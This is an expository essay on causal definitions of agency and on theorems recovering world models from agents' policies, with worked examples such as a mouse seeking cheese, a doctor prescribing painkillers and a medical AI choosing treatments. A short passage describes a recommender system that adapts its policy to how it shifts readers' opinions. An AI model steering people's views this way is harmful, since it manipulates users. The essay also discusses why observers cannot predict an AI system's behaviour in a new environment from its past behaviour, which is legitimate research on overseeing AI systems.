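In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

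Their simplest example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

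compared with 0.30 if it chooses left.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these variables a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its parents. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Dawid's regime indicators play a similar role, but Kenton and colleagues also let mechanisms influence one another. Pearl assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, but an agent changes its decision rule when other mechanisms change.

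Changing a mechanism is different from changing a value once. If an experimenter moves the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has learned the usual odds, the mouse has no reason to act differently. If she changes the odds for every round, it can learn about the change and adapt. Kenton and colleagues use both kinds of intervention in a procedure with four steps:

1. Hold all variables except two fixed, change one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if its distribution changes. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
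2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check whether V's mechanism still responds when nothing that W affects depends on W any longer. If it does, the agent cares about W for its own sake.
3. Check whether the response stops when nothing that V affects depends on V any longer. If it does, V was adapting for the sake of its effects.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility.

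With the mouse, the results are:

| What the experimenter changes | How the mouse's choice changes |
|---|---|
| Puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time | from right to left |
| Makes the mouse slip 75% of the time | from right to left |
| Makes getting the cheese independent of position, then changes the chance of slipping | no change |
| Makes position independent of the choice, then moves the cheese | no change |

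The first two rows show that the decision rule responds to both other mechanisms. The third row shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese, so position is not a utility. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so that arrow passes the check in step 2. The fourth row shows that it also passes the check in step 3. The procedure therefore identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

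### What the test assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that affects its own utility, and its decisions and utilities form a group separate from those of other agents.
- Agents learn about every change in a mechanism and respond in the best way.
- An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
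- Only decision rules adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

The first assumption rules out some ordinary cases, such as a robot and a person who both try to satisfy the person's preferences. They share a utility, so the procedure treats them as a single agent. The second assumption is demanding, because the procedure can miss an agent that fails to notice a change or adapts badly to it.

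The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly reason that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually is not, because it no longer adapts after training. By this standard, a language model with fixed parameters could still be an agent in a task where it changes its plan after reading that its actions now have different effects.

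The choice of variables can also change the labels. If the experimenter's model omits whether the mouse gets the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the utility.

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to correct an analysis in *Agent Incentives*. That paper proposed rewarding a recommendation system for clicks predicted from a model of the reader's original opinions, so that the system would have no incentive to change those opinions. In the ordinary diagram, no path runs from the recommendation through the reader's later opinions to the reward. But developers often fit such a model to data on past readers' behavior. If recommendations changed readers' opinions differently, the data would be different, and so would the predictions and the system's policy. The system is then adapting to how it influences people, which the ordinary diagram does not show. Kenton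 and colleagues conclude that one can trust the ordinary diagram only if the mechanisms of variables other than decisions do not respond to other mechanisms.

### Whether the two definitions form a circle

Heckerman and Shachter define causes by what decisions can change, while Kenton and colleagues identify decisions by causal experiments. Accepting both as complete definitions would be circular. To find out whether the ice affects the mouse's position, one would first have to know what someone could decide, which would itself require a causal experiment.

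The experimenter can avoid the circle by distinguishing her own decisions from the mouse's. She decides where to put the cheese and how slippery to make the floor. Using these as her decision variables, she can apply Heckerman and Shachter's definition to identify what they cause, including changes in the mouse's decision rule, and conclude that the mouse makes decisions too. She does not have to test whether she makes decisions first, but her own decisions then remain undefined. A causal test of them would require a second experimenter, whose decisions would also be undefined. Kenton and colleagues do not try to resolve this regress. They assume a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable, so they start with interventions, as Woodward does.

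The two accounts also define "decision" differently. Suppose a smoker would go on smoking whatever she learned about its effects. For Heckerman and Shachter, smoking is still a decision variable and can be a cause of her lung cancer. By Kenton and colleagues' test, it is not a decision, because no change in its effects would change what she does. A definition of cause needs Heckerman and Shachter's broader definition of decision, because smoking can cause her cancer even if she would never change her behavior in response to its effects.

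### Succeeding when the environment changes

If adapting to changes marks a system as an agent, what must the system know to adapt well? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, answer this question for an agent that makes one decision, possibly after observing part of its environment. The environment is a set of chance variables connected by a causal graph. An observer knows the agent's utility function and sees what the agent does, but need not see the chance variables.

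Shifts in the environment are interventions on its chance variables. A local intervention changes a variable independently of the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or turning "yes" into "no". In a mixed shift, one of several local interventions occurs at random, with known probabilities. The agent learns which shift has occurred but cannot practice in the new environment.

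Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best policy. The theorem requires that for every shift σ of this kind, the agent's policy π_σ has a regret of at most δ:

E(U | π_σ) ≥ E(U | best policy for σ) − δ.

The task must meet two further conditions. First, the decision can affect the agent's utility but must not affect any of the chance variables on which the utility depends. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a car does not. Second, no single policy can be best for all probabilities of the chance variables, since an agent with such a policy would never need to adapt.

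Under these conditions, if δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ and which may omit some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with the right causal model can find the best policy after any such shift and for any utility that depends on the same variables.

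The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning the exceptions have probability zero if one draws the numbers in the model from any smooth distribution.

### Reading a causal graph from a doctor's choices

The proof gives a method for extracting the graph. Suppose two diseases, X and Y, often occur together, and a doctor cannot test for either. A painkiller improves the condition of a patient with Y by 3 points and worsens that of any other patient by 1 point. An observer who knows these numbers wants to use the doctor's decisions about when to prescribe the painkiller to find out whether X causes Y.

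First, the hospital cures all patients of X. It then cures a randomly chosen fraction 1 − q of them of Y as well. The doctor knows q but not which patients were lucky. If q is zero, no one has Y and she should withhold the painkiller. As q rises, she reaches a point where she starts to prescribe it. Suppose this happens at q = 1/2. At that point the expected benefit to patients whom the hospital has not cured of Y must balance the loss of 1 point to the others:

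½ × benefit = ½ × 1.

The benefit is therefore 1 point. If p is the probability of having Y after a cure for X, then 3p − (1 − p) = 1, so p = 0.5.

Suppose everyone has X instead, and the doctor starts to prescribe at q = 1/3. The same calculation gives a benefit of 2 points and p = 0.75. Imposing X raises the probability of Y from 0.5 to 0.75, so X causes Y. If the two diseases occurred together only because Y caused X, the doctor would have changed her mind at the same value of q in both cases. No hospital would infect patients to carry out the test, but the theorem requires only that she would choose well if it did. Like Heckerman and Shachter's account, it relies heavily on imaginary interventions.

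If the doctor makes small mistakes, the observer learns less. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, the doctor might start to prescribe anywhere between q = 0.45 and 0.55 in the first case and between 0.30 and 0.37 in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still tell that X affects Y. With a regret of up to 0.3 points, the ranges do overlap, and the doctor might start to prescribe at q = 0.4 in both cases.

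For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect utility and work backward. At each step, they fix all variables except those on a path to utility and use the agent's switching points to calculate the next unknown probability.

The method was tested on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two binary hidden variables and a choice between two decisions. It found the correct direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions. The agents were simulated, with mistakes drawn at random within the permitted regret, so the experiment tests the extraction method and does not show that trained AI systems are this robust.

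The method recovers a model that is enough to predict the results of interventions but not to answer counterfactual questions, such as the one the two doctors disagreed about.

The theorem's assumption concerns only the quality of one decision, while its conclusion covers relations among variables that the observer never sees, so the inference is not trivial. The assumption is strong, though, because it covers shifts in every relevant variable, including those that the agent cannot observe. A critic could say that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes, since an agent that chooses well after every intervention already seems to understand causes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal part of the graph, and they expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment.

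### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the environment, which stays the same while the goals change. They are responding to a long dispute over whether intelligent agents need models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent only needs to react to what it perceives.

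The phrase "world model" has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use it for models that predict how an environment changes, for learned simulators, and for models that generate future observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues mean a transition model, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action *a* in state s.

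They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of up to n steps, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

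Richens and colleagues prove that for any n greater than 1 an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.14 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and 0.014 if it can handle goals of 5,001. Agents that pursue long goals must therefore encode accurate information even if they often fail. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error with 51 steps could be as high as 0.028, nearly three times the probability itself.

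In this method, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and watches which alternative it pursues. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a machine starts when a robot presses its button. The robot's goal is either to raise a red flag and then have the machine start more than k times in 100 attempts, or to raise a green flag and then have it start at most k times. A competent robot raises the red flag when k is low and the green flag when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, the probability that the machine starts must be close to 0.7.

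The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a robot must light a lamp with its next action and can use either of two switches. It will choose the first switch whether the switches work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or of 0.51 and 0.50. Its choice can show which switch is better, but Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect short-sighted agent places no limit on any single transition probability.

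They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behavior. They varied the length of the records and repeated the experiment 10 times with different records. However long the records were, the agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal length for which the agents' average failure rate was at most 4%. This suggests that the method can work with agents that are not fully competent, though most practical tasks are far more complex than an environment with 20 fully observable states.

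The preference-based theorems of Savage and of Halpern and Piermont recover an agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, and one can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues recover the actual environment because they assume that the agent succeeds in it. If one assumes instead that the agent nearly succeeds according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is false.

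The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks look for more direct evidence by altering what seems to be a network's representation of the world and checking whether its behavior changes to match. In one such study, discussed by Richens and Everitt, a language model had been trained to predict legal moves in Othello, and changing its internal record of the board changed its predictions accordingly. But Richens and colleagues warn that requiring this kind of consistency before crediting an agent with a world model risks circular reasoning, since an agent that adapts consistently to interventions must already have a causal model.

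### Transition models and causal graphs

An agent can have a perfect transition model without knowing how the parts of its environment affect one another at a given moment. Suppose that when a robot presses a button, there is a 0.8 probability that a motor runs and a light is on, and otherwise both are off. The motor may power the light, or the light may trigger a sensor that starts the motor. Both arrangements give the same transition probabilities, so the robot can pursue any goal involving the motor and the light just as well without knowing which is right.

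If someone disconnects the motor, the light will stay off in the first arrangement when the robot presses the button, but in the second it will still come on 80% of the time. A robot that has to do well after such changes, without further practice, needs to know the direction of causation. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

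Heckerman and Shachter's definition gives a matching result. When the only decision is whether to press the button, the motor and the light are each a cause of the other in both arrangements, as in the coin bet. If someone can also disconnect the motor, the motor remains a cause of the light only in the first arrangement.

A transition model contains some causal information, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge their agents need, and what happens when the agent cannot see the whole state, as in the two-door game.

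### Predicting an agent in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that watching an agent in one environment, even for a long time, is often not enough to predict what it will do elsewhere, even if its decisions contain a causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent has a causal model, maximizes expected utility according to it, and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where it has been working. They call such an agent "grounded" in that environment.

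In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. An observer knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones. The probabilities of a good outcome are:

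| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system always preferred the second treatment for the original patients. It will keep preferring that treatment if it has the first model but will switch if it has the second model, and its past behavior doesn't show which model it has.

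The observer can still narrow down the possibilities. Two fifths of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure, so the observer knows how such patients respond to each treatment. Half of this group did well with the first treatment, which is 0.2 of all patients. The outcomes for the remaining three fifths of patients are unknown once the second drug changes their blood pressure, so the first treatment's probability of success is between 0.2 and 0.8. Everyone in the healthy group did well with the second treatment, so its probability of success is between 0.4 and 1.0. The second treatment's advantage is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. If the lower limit had been above zero, the observer could have ruled out the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way.

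Bellot and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem about robust agents. Richens and Everitt extract the causal graph from the agent's policies under a very large set of shifts. An observer who had all of those policies would already know how the agent would act in each new environment. Bellot and colleagues' observer has seen the agent in only one environment, which is closer to the position of a company deciding whether to deploy a system more widely. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from behavior alone whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, and argue that developers should therefore study the systems' world models directly.

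### Information about causes and the definition of cause

These theorems show that successful decisions can carry a great deal of information about causes, but they don't show that decisions define causation. Richens and Everitt begin with an environment that already has a causal graph and use that graph to determine what a shift does and which policy is best afterward. An observer can then infer the graph from good policies.

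In their theorem, the agent's decision cannot change the variables whose causal relations it reveals, so by Heckerman and Shachter's definition, those variables have no causes with respect to that decision. The doctor's prescriptions reveal that disease X causes disease Y, but the painkiller affects neither. To apply the decision-based definition here, one has to consider the decisions of whoever cures or imposes the diseases.

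The exceptions to the theorem show even more clearly that one variable can cause another without affecting which decision is best. Richens and Everitt describe a variable X that affects only how widely another variable Y varies around its average. The agent's utility is the sum of Y and a number that depends on its decision, so changing X never changes which decision is best. Even a perfect agent's choices would therefore reveal nothing about the link between X and Y. Heckerman and Shachter would still count X as a cause of Y with respect to the decision of someone who could change X, because that person could change the value of Y in a particular case.
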